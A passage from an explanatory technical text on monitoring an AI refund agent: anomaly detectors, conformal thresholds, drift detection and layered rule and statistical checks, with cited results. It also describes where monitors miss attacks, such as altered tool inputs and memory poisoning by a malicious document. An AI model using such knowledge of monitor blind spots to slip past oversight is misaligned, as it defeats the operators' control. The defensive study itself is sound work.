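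AgentGuard, Koohestani's tool for learning a probabilistic model from an agent's actions, differs in that it keeps updating the model while the agent works and uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result. In the example of a bug-repair program, the agent chooses whether to run the tests, and the model assigns a probability to their passing. The model checker Storm can then calculate the highest probability of success over all possible choices, or the lowest expected number of steps. A very high number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and the operator can stop it before it uses up its budget.

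AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Developers have to define its states by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of whether it makes agents safer. AgentGuard updates its model while the agent runs, so the model can follow changes in the agent's behaviour, but early in a deployment the model is based on very few observations.

### When the estimates hold

A chain can give misleading estimates when it groups cases with different risks into one state. Suppose that in 20 of the shop's 100 skipped lookups, the customer had pasted an order confirmation into the chat, and the agent attempted a refund in 8 of those. In the other 80, it attempted 2. The chain puts all 100 in one state and assigns them a risk of 10 per cent, although the risk is 40 per cent with a pasted confirmation and 2.5 per cent without. If the shop started asking customers to paste their confirmations, the overall rate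 could rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent even if the agent responded to each kind of customer as before.

This example breaks the Markov property, which requires that the next move depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. A language model bases each action on the whole conversation, so an agent whose refund the engine has just blocked may behave differently from one that has not yet attempted a refund. The shop can add such facts to the state, but each addition spreads the same traces over more states, leaving fewer observations of each. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers sampling error but not errors caused by states that omit something important.

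*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents a tool, TraceToChain, that tests the assumption that an agent's next move depends only on its current state. It compares the learned chain with one in which the next move also depends on the previous state, and checks whether the learned chain predicts how many steps successful runs take. In 15 simulated sets of traces where the previous state did matter, the comparison detected this dependence every time, but the run-length check never did. The combined test also accepted all 30 simulated sets generated by a chain without this dependence. These results come only from artificial traces, and passing the test does not rule out a dependence on something further back in the conversation.

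All the estimates in this section also assume that future conversations resemble the sample. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the refund agent makes an unjustified refund in 1 per cent of conversations about gifts and in no others, and that gifts make up 2 per cent of conversations in spring. The overall rate is 0.02 per cent, well within the limit. A sample of 3,000 spring conversations would include about 60 about gifts and have a 55 per cent chance of containing no unjustified refunds. If gifts make up 30 per cent of conversations after Christmas, the same agent's overall rate rises to 0.3 per cent, or 30 unjustified refunds a day.

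The shop can protect itself by sampling each kind of conversation separately. If reviewers checked 300 conversations about gifts, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these failures. The shop could also recalculate the overall failure rate whenever the mix of customers changed. This works only if someone has thought to distinguish the kinds of conversation that fail at different rates.

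## Detecting unusual behaviour before and after execution

Sampling each kind of conversation separately finds failures only in the kinds that someone has thought to list. Anomaly detection can find failures in other kinds. A program records how the agent normally behaves and flags behaviour that would be improbable for it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates this task from failure diagnosis, which explains failures that people already know about. A flag shows only that a conversation was unusual, so someone still has to check whether it did any harm.

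### Setting up a detector

An operator can build a detector in five steps:

1. Choose features of the trace, such as the order of tool calls, the reason for the refund or the customer's number of earlier refunds.
2. Record a baseline of conversations that reviewers have accepted.
3. Give each new conversation a score that rises as its features become less probable under the baseline.
4. Set a threshold for the score.
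5. Decide what an alarm does. It can start a review, hold a payment or end the conversation.

Suppose the refund shop uses only the order of the tool calls. It estimates from the baseline how often each action $a_i$ follows the previous one, and gives a trace of $n$ events the score

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_{i-1})$$

In the baseline, 98 per cent of conversations start with a lookup, 30 per cent of lookups lead straight to a refund, 95 per cent of refunds lead to an email, and 90 per cent of emails end the conversation. A trace with one lookup, one refund and one email scores 0.50. If only 1 per cent of refunds lead straight to another refund, the same trace with three refunds in a row instead of one scores 2.55.

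This score can't distinguish a refund for a mug that broke last week from a refund for a mug bought three years ago, because the tool calls come in the same order. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much such details matter by training classifiers to separate normal agent sessions from sessions in which an attacker had altered tool inputs or outputs. A classifier that used tool names and a few simple measurements gave the attacked session the higher score in 64 per cent of random pairs of one attacked and one normal session, where guessing would give 50. With the text of the arguments and results, the figure was 91.7 per cent, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 97.5 per cent with the same text.

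Zavrak also found a common flaw in such tests. When sessions from the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier without text seemed to reach 89.8 per cent, because it could recognise the task instead of the attack. The shop should therefore test its detector on kinds of conversation left out of the baseline.

### When to score

The same shop can score a plan, a run in progress, a finished trace or a large group of traces.

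| Scored | Evidence | What an alarm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The customer's request and the proposed steps | Prevent every action |
| Run in progress | The steps and tool results so far | Prevent the remaining actions |
| Finished trace | The whole conversation | Start a review or an attempt to recover the money |
| Many traces | Patterns across customers and days | Reveal a change that no single trace shows |

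Checks before execution have to be fast because a customer is waiting. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) uses a small neural network to score an agent's plan in 32 milliseconds. On synthetic tests, its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was between 0.88 and 0.94. Language models acting as judges reached up to 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds. That delay is hardly noticeable in a refund conversation, so the shop could use the slower check before each payment. *TrajAD* (2026) uses a specially trained language model during the run and stops the agent before its next step if it finds an anomaly.

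### How TraceAegis works

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a detector for recorded traces that needs only the tool calls and their results. Their main example is a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms, asks one tool which departments to visit, and gets a checklist for each department. The detector works as follows:

1. It arranges the tools in levels, based on their order in normal traces. The tool that lists symptom keywords is at level 1, and the tool that recommends departments is at level 2. The checklist tools share level 3 because the agent can call them in any order.
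2. It splits each trace into units that contain one tool from each level. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model turns each unit into a rule with conditions, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. The language model merges rules that have the same sequence of tools, giving "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
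5. The detector splits a new trace in the same way. If a unit has a sequence that never occurred in the normal traces, it raises an alarm. Otherwise, the language model checks whether the conditions fit the merged rule. A psychiatric referral for back pain has a familiar sequence but fails this check.

For the refund agent, the merged rule might be that a broken, wrong or missing item leads to a refund. A refund after a question about opening hours would then raise an alarm.

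The test data came from the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues recorded 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of tools, and the other half a familiar sequence with the wrong content. For comparison, the researchers had five language models judge the traces without the learned rules, then used the same models inside TraceAegis.

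On the clinic traces, DeepSeek-V3 detected 77.7 per cent of the anomalies by itself and 96.3 per cent within TraceAegis. The gains were largest for familiar sequences with the wrong content. DeepSeek-V3 found 84 of the 150 such anomalies in the purchasing traces by itself and 130 within TraceAegis. The levels contributed most of the benefit. Removing them lowered the F1 score on the clinic traces from 0.965 to 0.756, because the language model mixed several departments into one muddled rule. Removing the conditions lowered it only to 0.908.

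TraceAegis had a less consistent effect on false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that it reduced false alarms on 300 normal clinic traces from 15 to 10 with DeepSeek-V3, but raised them from 6 to 23 with GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it found 132 of 140 planted changes to the order of an agent's steps, but Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate there. All of these agents had largely fixed workflows. An agent that plans freely would produce many harmless sequences of steps that never occurred in its baseline.

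### Judges and failure predictors

A language model acting as a judge compares a trace with a description of good behaviour, while an anomaly detector compares it with past behaviour. If the refund agent gives every customer the wrong return address, a judge with the right address in its instructions can flag the mistake, but an anomaly detector would treat the wrong address as normal. The detector can, however, flag a sudden run of refunds for one product even if the judge's instructions don't cover such patterns. TraceAegis combines the two approaches by learning rules from past traces and using a language model to apply them.

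An operator with records of failed runs can also train a program to predict failure. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small neural network that updates its estimate of the risk after each step. One test used 10,832 runs from τ²-Bench, a newer version of the customer service benchmark τ-bench. The table shows how well each method recognised runs that would fail within three steps. Random guessing would have an average precision of about 0.09, and a perfect method would have 1.

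| Method | What it learned from | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | Successful and failed runs | 0.70 |
| Older neural network using tool names and status | Successful and failed runs | 0.62 |
| PCA, a statistical anomaly detector | Successful runs | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge | Written instructions only | 0.40 |
| DeepLog, which predicts the next event | Successful runs | 0.30 |
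| LogBERT, which predicts hidden events | Successful runs | 0.07 |

The judge's result is less certain because the judge scored a sample of only 200 partial runs. Even so, the programs that had learned from failures clearly did best. However, every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on new tasks. The shop could use such a predictor for failures it has seen many times and an anomaly detector for new ones.

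The timing of the warning also matters. PCA flagged every failed run on τ²-Bench, but on average less than a tenth of the run was left. PrefixGuard's first warning came with 17 per cent of the run left when it predicted failure within three steps, and with 55 per cent left when it predicted failure at any later point. The earlier warnings caught 88 per cent of the failures instead of nearly all. ProbGuard also warns during a run, but an expert has to define the unsafe state in advance.

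### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

A score of 2.55 means little until the shop knows how often acceptable conversations score that high. Conformal calibration answers this by ranking a new conversation among acceptable ones. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply the standard formula to language models that screen emails. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the scores of $n$ conversations that reviewers have accepted and that the detector did not learn from. A new conversation with score $s$ gets the value

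$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and the detector raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false alarm rate the shop will accept.

Suppose the shop has 999 accepted conversations, and 4 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then $p = 5/1{,}000$, which is below an $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, so the detector raises an alarm. If the new conversation is acceptable and comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm. Tied scores can only make false alarms rarer. This holds for any score, including a useless one, because it depends only on ranks.

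With $n$ accepted conversations, the smallest possible value of $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 of them. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 in any case. In their tests with only 100, the average false alarm rate was below the 1 per cent target, but the rate for an individual calibration set could exceed it.

The guarantee covers the average false alarm rate over possible calibration sets and future conversations. When Huang and colleagues set a limit of 10 per cent, the average false alarm rates on τ²-Bench were between 10.8 and 13.1 per cent. This doesn't contradict the theorem. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points around the target, and all the τ²-Bench results used the same split of the data. An operator who needs more certainty about a particular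 threshold should set the target below the highest rate they can accept.

A monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in one run. PrefixGuard accounts for this by calibrating on the highest score in each successful run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which instead divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failing run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one. If those probabilities are correct, a monitor that stops a run when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ will stop a successful run with probability at most $\alpha$, however many steps the run has.

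Conformal calibration controls false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector finds anything. In the email tests, GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many harmless and harmful emails got the same score. At a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the calibrated threshold caught only 56 per cent of the unwanted emails. Averaging three varied scores from GPT-4o raised detection to 73 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, which gave 11 different scores, calibration reduced false alarms from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent and detection from 94 to 88 per cent. These are old models, but the same problem can affect any judge that gives only a few distinct scores.

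The guarantee no longer holds when new acceptable conversations differ in distribution from the calibration set. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $\varepsilon$, meaning that no event differs in probability by more than $\varepsilon$, the false alarm rate can rise to $\alpha + \varepsilon$. In the earlier example, gifts made up 2 per cent of conversations in spring and 30 per cent after Christmas. That change alone can make $\varepsilon$ as large as 0.28, so a threshold set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate could produce a rate of up to 29 per cent. The shop can avoid this by calibrating separate thresholds for gifts and for other conversations, which stay valid when only the mix of the two changes. If the detector's model or prompt changes, the shop has to score the accepted conversations again and recalibrate. If the refund agent changes, the shop needs new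 conversations for calibration.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a valid 1 per cent false alarm rate can leave reviewers with mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this for programs that look for intruders in computer networks. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a conversation is bad ($B$) given an alarm ($A$) is

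$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B)\,P(A \mid B)}{P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\neg B)\,P(A \mid \neg B)}$$

Suppose 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations are bad, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are true. Catching all 10 bad conversations would raise that share to 9 per cent, but reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent.

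The next table shows the same calculation for TraceAegis's clinic results. Half of the clinic test traces were abnormal, compared with one in a thousand at the shop.

| Detector | Detected | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Example with fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
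| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% | 10 | 333 | 3% |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 7.7% | 10 | 766 | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as a judge | 77.7% | 2.0% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

An F1 score from a balanced test can be misleading. TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B had a higher F1 score than the same model acting as a judge, 0.948 against 0.865. In the shop's setting, it would find two more bad conversations a day but raise more than 500 extra false alarms. The refund agent's actual rates would differ from those in the test.

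Axelsson worried that people would learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The shop can reduce this risk by ranking alarms and limiting the number that reviewers receive each day.

Reviewing alarms can be worth the effort even when few of them are real. At two minutes each, reviewing the 109 alarms in the first example takes under four hours and finds 9 bad conversations. A random daily sample of 109 conversations would contain a bad one about every nine days. Automatic refusal at the same threshold would be much harder to justify, because it would turn away about 11 honest customers for every bad refund it stopped.

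### Detecting small shifts across many runs

Some changes are too small to detect in any one conversation. Suppose the share of conversations with two refunds rises from 2 to 4 per cent after the shop changes its prompt. A conversation with two refunds is too common to justify an alarm, but the increase means 200 more such conversations a day.

Testing the recent average after every conversation works poorly because each test is another opportunity for an extreme result to occur by chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a standard statistical test with a 5 per cent error rate each time a new observation arrived, and it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the data streams in which nothing changed.

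The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up evidence of a change and starts again when the evidence points the other way. In the form given by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, the evidence after conversation $n$ is

$$M_n = \frac{p_1(X_n)}{p_0(X_n)} \cdot \max(M_{n-1}, 1), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of the observation $X_n$ before and after the change. (Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum in the method's name.) A conversation with two refunds multiplies the evidence by 0.04/0.02, or 2. Any other conversation multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. While the rate is 2 per cent, the evidence tends to shrink, and the maximum in the formula stops it from falling so low that it would take a long time to recover. Once the rate reaches 4 per cent, the evidence grows by about 0.8 per cent per conversation on average.

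If the shop raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$ conversations. A threshold of 100,000 therefore gives at most one false alarm every ten days on average. After the change, $M_n$ takes about 1,450 conversations, or three and a half hours, to reach that threshold. Tripling the threshold makes false alarms three times rarer but adds only about 140 conversations to the delay.

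One can think of this method as betting. A gambler stakes money on a change, at odds that bring no expected profit if nothing has changed, so a large gain is evidence of a change. Statisticians call the payoff of such a bet an e-value. Shin and colleagues use this idea to keep the false alarm guarantee when the exact probabilities are unknown. For example, they tracked a basketball team's winning and losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team had been losing by at least one point on average. Their method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

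The shop still has to decide what to bet on. Monitoring double refunds would not reveal that the agent had started to give false delivery dates. A very broad measure covers more kinds of change but responds more slowly to each. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor choose its next bet using the data it has already received. For example, it can ask a language model to suggest what seems different about recent texts. On three real datasets, this method detected changes faster than fixed measures did at the same false alarm level. The guarantee becomes exact only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

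Monitoring all conversations together can also hide a change that affects only some of them. When Li slightly lowered quality in a single topic, a monitor of the overall average never detected the drop, but separate monitors for each topic did. With 20 monitors, the shop would have to multiply each threshold by 20 to keep the same overall false alarm guarantee. This would delay detection of the double refunds by about 380 conversations of the affected kind.

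### Failures and remedies

Harmful behaviour can look normal. Zavrak's detector found 36.8 per cent of the 57 sessions in which attackers had altered only the inputs to a tool, compared with 86.9 per cent of those in which they had altered both inputs and outputs. Like the policy engine, a detector can't tell a false claim about a broken mug from an honest one with the same recorded details. Looking at several conversations together may help, since six broken mugs reported from one address in a month are unusual even if each claim is not. The shop should also review a random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm, to estimate how many bad ones the detector misses.

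New behaviour can be harmless. When the shop starts selling furniture, customers will mention missing screws for the first time, and the detector will flag many of those conversations. Reviewers can check a sample and add the good ones to the baseline. Until the baseline has enough of these conversations to calibrate the detector's threshold, people have to review them without relying on it.

The baseline may already contain errors. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules and found that 21 broke at least one, including six that broke the rule about where a refund may go. A detector that learned from all the successful runs would treat these violations as normal. Adding good traces to TraceAegis would not correct such an error, because its levels and sequences keep every relation found in earlier traces.

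Errors in the calibration set also make a detector miss more bad conversations. Suppose 20 of the 999 supposedly good conversations are bad, and that bad conversations always score higher than good ones. At a 1 per cent threshold, a new conversation raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten. A new bad conversation and the 20 similar ones in the set take the top 21 places, so its chance of raising an alarm is 10 in 21. The detector therefore misses over half of the bad conversations. It also raises no false alarms, which makes it look better. The shop can remove many errors by running its deterministic checks on the calibration set before using it, but reviewers still have to look for unjustified refunds.

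A baseline that the shop keeps updating can miss gradual drift. If unjustified refunds rise by 5 per cent a week, each week looks much like the last, but the number doubles in about 14 weeks. A fixed baseline kept alongside the updated one would reveal the increase, but it fails if performance is already declining when the shop records it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a decline that began with the first turn of long conversations, so there was no healthy period to use as a reference. The same paper warns against copying a detector from one model to another. A cumulative sum rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 planted drifts in a second model and 1 of 18 in a third.

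The customers, the tools or the judge can drift as well as the agent. To separate a change in the judge from a change in the product, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have labelled. Because the examples and labels never change, any new gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. This method detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. It was less reliable after a change to the judge's prompt, identifying the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. The rescoring must be frequent enough to reveal a change in the judge before that change sets off the main alarm. Similarly, the shop can replay a fixed set of old requests to find out whether the agent has changed or only its customers have.

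Harm may also go unnoticed until long after the conversation. If the shop discovers unjustified refunds only in a monthly audit, an agent that issues ten a day can issue 300 before anyone notices. Reconciling the agent's records with the payment ledger would not reveal these refunds, because the two agree. Holding unusual refunds for a few hours gives reviewers time to act, and keeping complete traces lets them search for earlier cases once they have found one. The shop can also wait until after the audit to add conversations to the baseline, though the baseline will then be at least a month out of date.

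*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a malicious document changes an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated conversation weeks later. Each event may look normal by itself. Recording the source of every memory entry would at least let investigators connect the two. The survey covers 116 papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests threats that develop across sessions, so there is little evidence of how well any detector handles them.

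## Combining rule-based and statistical checks in one system

A policy engine can cap a refund but can't determine whether the customer deserved it. An anomaly detector may flag an undeserved refund, but it also misses some and flags some legitimate ones. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, conclude that an agent needs both kinds of defence because neither is enough by itself.

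The first layer is a policy engine that runs outside the language model. It might block any purchase above $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Such limits are predictable, and people can test and audit them. But the people who write a rule can't foresee every context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may leak the document, and a simple rule treats both cases alike.

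The second layer uses AI models that can take context into account. Developers can train the agent's own model to ignore instructions hidden in data, use smaller models to detect signs of an attack, or have a model predict whether a plan will end badly. A new kind of attack may still get past these models, so Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. A prediction of high risk can also trigger stricter rules in the first layer.

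This argument rests on the weaknesses of each layer rather than on experimental results. It establishes that each layer has gaps, but not that the other layer fills them. Díaz and Olive (2025) call the approach an "aspirational framework" in their abstract.

### The case for relying mainly on one kind

An operator could still rely almost entirely on rules. Rules run in milliseconds and give the same result every time, and a proof can cover every input. Statistical checks raise false alarms and need recalibrating whenever the agent or its customers change. When a rule misses something, the operator can often give it more information instead of adding a statistical check. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks an agent's plans against nine rules and searches the arguments for sensitive values. When the monitor judged each turn separately, it caught none of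 95 dangerous steps in long sessions. With a record of earlier turns, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. This improvement needed no additional learned component, though the researchers wrote the sessions themselves and real ones may be harder.

A statistical check improves on the rules only if it uses relevant evidence that they leave out. The same researchers tested their monitor on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. It flagged about 70 per cent of the harmful tasks and 68 per cent of the harmless ones, which is little better than guessing. Many tasks in the two groups use the same tools and differ only in what the user wants, and the monitor doesn't read the user's request. The shop has the same problem with honest and false claims about broken mugs. Adding a learned risk score made no difference, because the score used only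 features of the plan.

The case for relying mainly on a language model as a judge gets stronger as the models improve. A judge with the refund policy in its prompt can apply both the written rules and unwritten expectations. Hossain and colleagues also wrote 200 test cases that deliberately avoided the vocabulary of their rules. On these, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, recognised the unsafe plans better than their monitor did, with an F1 score of 0.956 against 0.881.

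Language-model judges are less convincing on questions with an exact answer. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash judged over 2,000 agent traces. Although it received the whole conversation, every tool call and the source code of the benchmark's own grader, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had found by exact matching on tool-call arguments. Adding the server's audit logs didn't help with those 12 and produced two more false alarms. The comparison favours the grader, because the list of violations came from it, and a newer judge would probably miss fewer. But the shop gains nothing by using a language model to check whether 180 is more than 18, and a message that misleads the agent may also mislead a judge that reads it. One line of code can do this check with almost no computation, and an engineer can prove that the line is correct.

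Rule-based and statistical checks should each handle the tasks that suit the guarantees they can offer, as Sigloch and Benzmüller recommend. Their software also separates hard stops, which prevent it from generating a report, from warnings, which do not. However, *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that rules can always give the same verdict and still omit part of the intended policy.

### One refund through four checks

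The shop can arrange its checks in a grid.

| | Before the payment | After the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The policy engine checks the lookup, the price, the customer's daily total and the shop's daily total | A program compares the trace with the rules and the payment ledger |
| Statistical | A detector scores how unusual the conversation is | Reviewers judge a random sample, and a monitor looks for changes across many conversations |

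Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photo. The agent looks up the order and proposes refunding the full $150 price. The policy engine confirms that the agent has looked up this order, that the refund does not exceed the price, and that the customer has received no other refund today, so all the rules allow the payment.

The anomaly detector then scores the conversation. This is the fourth broken item reported from the same address in a month, and only 4 of 999 accepted conversations score as high. That is below the shop's 1 per cent threshold, so the software holds the payment and alerts an employee. The employee finds that all four items came from one badly packed delivery and approves the refund. The engine must then check the refund again, because the customer may have received another refund while this one was waiting.

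That evening, a program finds one matching payment in the ledger. The conversation is also in the day's random sample, so a second reviewer, who doesn't know about the alarm, decides whether the refund was justified. The shop uses this second verdict to estimate its failure rate. It can't simply add the verdicts on alarms to that estimate, because conversations that raise alarms are not a random sample.

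### Which check has final authority

The anomaly detector in this example could delay a refund that the engine had allowed. It must never be able to release one that the engine has blocked. Let $\mathrm{ok}(s,a)$ again mean that the hard rules allow action $a$ when the records are in state $s$, and let $g(s,a)$ mean that the statistical checks raise no objection. The software should execute the action only if

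$$\mathrm{ok}(s,a) \wedge g(s,a)$$

Adding $g$ can only remove actions from the set that the engine allows, so every invariant proved for $\mathrm{ok}$ still holds, even if the detector is broken or a customer has fooled it. If a low anomaly score could override a block, the condition would become $\mathrm{ok}(s,a) \vee g(s,a)$. The proof of the refund cap would then no longer apply, because a detector mistake could allow a refund of any size.

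The software can respond to a high score without refusing the action. It could lower the customer's limit from 200 to 50 dollars, remove the refund tool for the rest of the conversation, or call a person. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combines rules with a language model judge. When the two disagree, the more severe verdict applies, and if the software can't reach the judge, it refers the action for review.

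NEXUS gives its learned score more power. Each of its rules has a severity, and a plan that breaks two critical rules is always blocked. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, NEXUS blocks it if the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. In a test on 128 plans, using the score raised the share of correct responses from 36.7 to 64.1 per cent, where the possible responses were to allow, block, ask for confirmation or ask for a revision. The score made the system stricter in that test by changing 35 requests for confirmation into blocks, all of them correctly. But when the score is low, the user can approve a plan that breaks a critical rule. That may be acceptable for a personal assistant whose user owns the files at risk, but the refund agent's user is the customer who wants the money. The shop could use such a score to choose a response when a minor rule fails,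 such as a missing reason code, but it should enforce the caps regardless of the score.

A hard check also shouldn't depend on the component it checks. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005. The tanks that fed those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both fuel control computers had faults, and the one in charge could not get its commands to the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

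### How much the shop can lose

With these checks in place, the shop can estimate its losses from unjustified refunds. If it handles $N$ conversations a day, at most a share $p$ of them end in an unjustified refund, no customer can receive more than $c$, and the shop detects and reverses a share $r$ of the unjustified refunds, then

$$\text{expected daily loss} \;\le\; N\,p\,c\,(1-r)$$

Here $N$ is 10,000 and the cap $c$ is 200 dollars. The statistical bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, or 10 unjustified refunds a day, so the expected loss before any recovery is at most 2,000 dollars a day. Detecting and reversing 90 per cent of the unjustified refunds lowers that bound to 200 dollars.

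Only the cap in this formula is proved. The failure rate and the recovery rate are estimated from samples, and the recovery rate is easy to overstate. If the shop detects 90 per cent of unjustified refunds but only half of those customers return the money, $r$ is 0.45 and the expected loss is 1,100 dollars. This expected loss is an average. If unjustified refunds are independent and average 10 a day, about one day in 20 will have more than 15 of them, so a one-day loss of 3,200 dollars before recoveries would not prove the estimate wrong.

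If the estimate is wrong, perhaps because a new prompt makes the agent approve every request, only the cap still holds, and the shop could lose 2 million dollars in a day. The 20,000-dollar cap on all refunds in a day, suggested earlier, closes most of this gap:

| What the shop can rely on | Bound on the daily loss | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Customer cap, failure rate and 90% recovery | 200 dollars | Average |
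| Customer cap and failure rate | 2,000 dollars | Average |
| Customer cap and total cap | 20,000 dollars | Limit on every day |
| Customer cap only | 2 million dollars | Limit on every day |

If genuine refunds usually total $8,000 a day and peaked at $14,000 last year, a daily cap of $20,000 will rarely affect an honest customer. When the agent reaches the cap, the software should pass further requests to staff instead of refusing them.

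Reaching the cap is also strong evidence that something has changed, so the shop should require a person to investigate before the agent receives the next day's allowance. Otherwise, a fault that nobody notices for a week could cost 140,000 dollars without exceeding the cap.

### When two checks miss the same refunds

To reduce the remaining loss, the shop might add a second detector. Suppose each detector misses 10 per cent of unjustified refunds. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. Without that assumption, the two miss rates $a$ and $b$ imply only that

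$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

The joint miss rate could therefore be anything from zero to 10 per cent. If both detectors miss the same refunds, the expected loss stays at 200 dollars instead of falling to 20.

Misses tend to coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 10 per cent of unjustified refunds involve a false claim that closely resembles an honest one. Each detector misses 55 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest, which makes 10 per cent overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the probability that both detectors miss a refund is

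$$0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0325$$

The two detectors both miss the same case 3.25 per cent of the time, more than three times the 1 per cent that comes from multiplying their overall miss rates. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance between their miss rates across easy and hard cases. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs did not fail independently, although using several of them still improved reliability on average.

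Checks that share a component are more likely to fail together. For example, two judges built on the same language model may misread the same message. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* notes that using different language models only partly solves this, because their training data overlap and they all examine the same plan. Similarly, according to *GURU* (2026), the main concern with control software in the nuclear industry is a fault that every identical copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the shop, different evidence probably matters more than a different model. A second judge that reads the customer's message will share some of the first one's mistakes, but checking the carrier's damage records could catch a lie that fooled both judges.

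The shop can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same known unjustified refunds and counting the ones that both miss. If no refund in a random sample of 300 gets past both, the joint miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the shop knows about these refunds only because someone caught them, so the sample probably contains too few of the ones that are hardest to detect.

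When checks cover different requirements, such as the refund amount and the email recipient, their failures do less harm if they occur in the same conversations than if they are spread over many, because fewer customers are affected. The same is true of the steps of a long run. The shop therefore has to ask whether one working check is enough to prevent a particular harm or whether every check has to work.

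### A check that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found that multiplying probabilities is justified when one of the two checks is so simple that it may have no relevant faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

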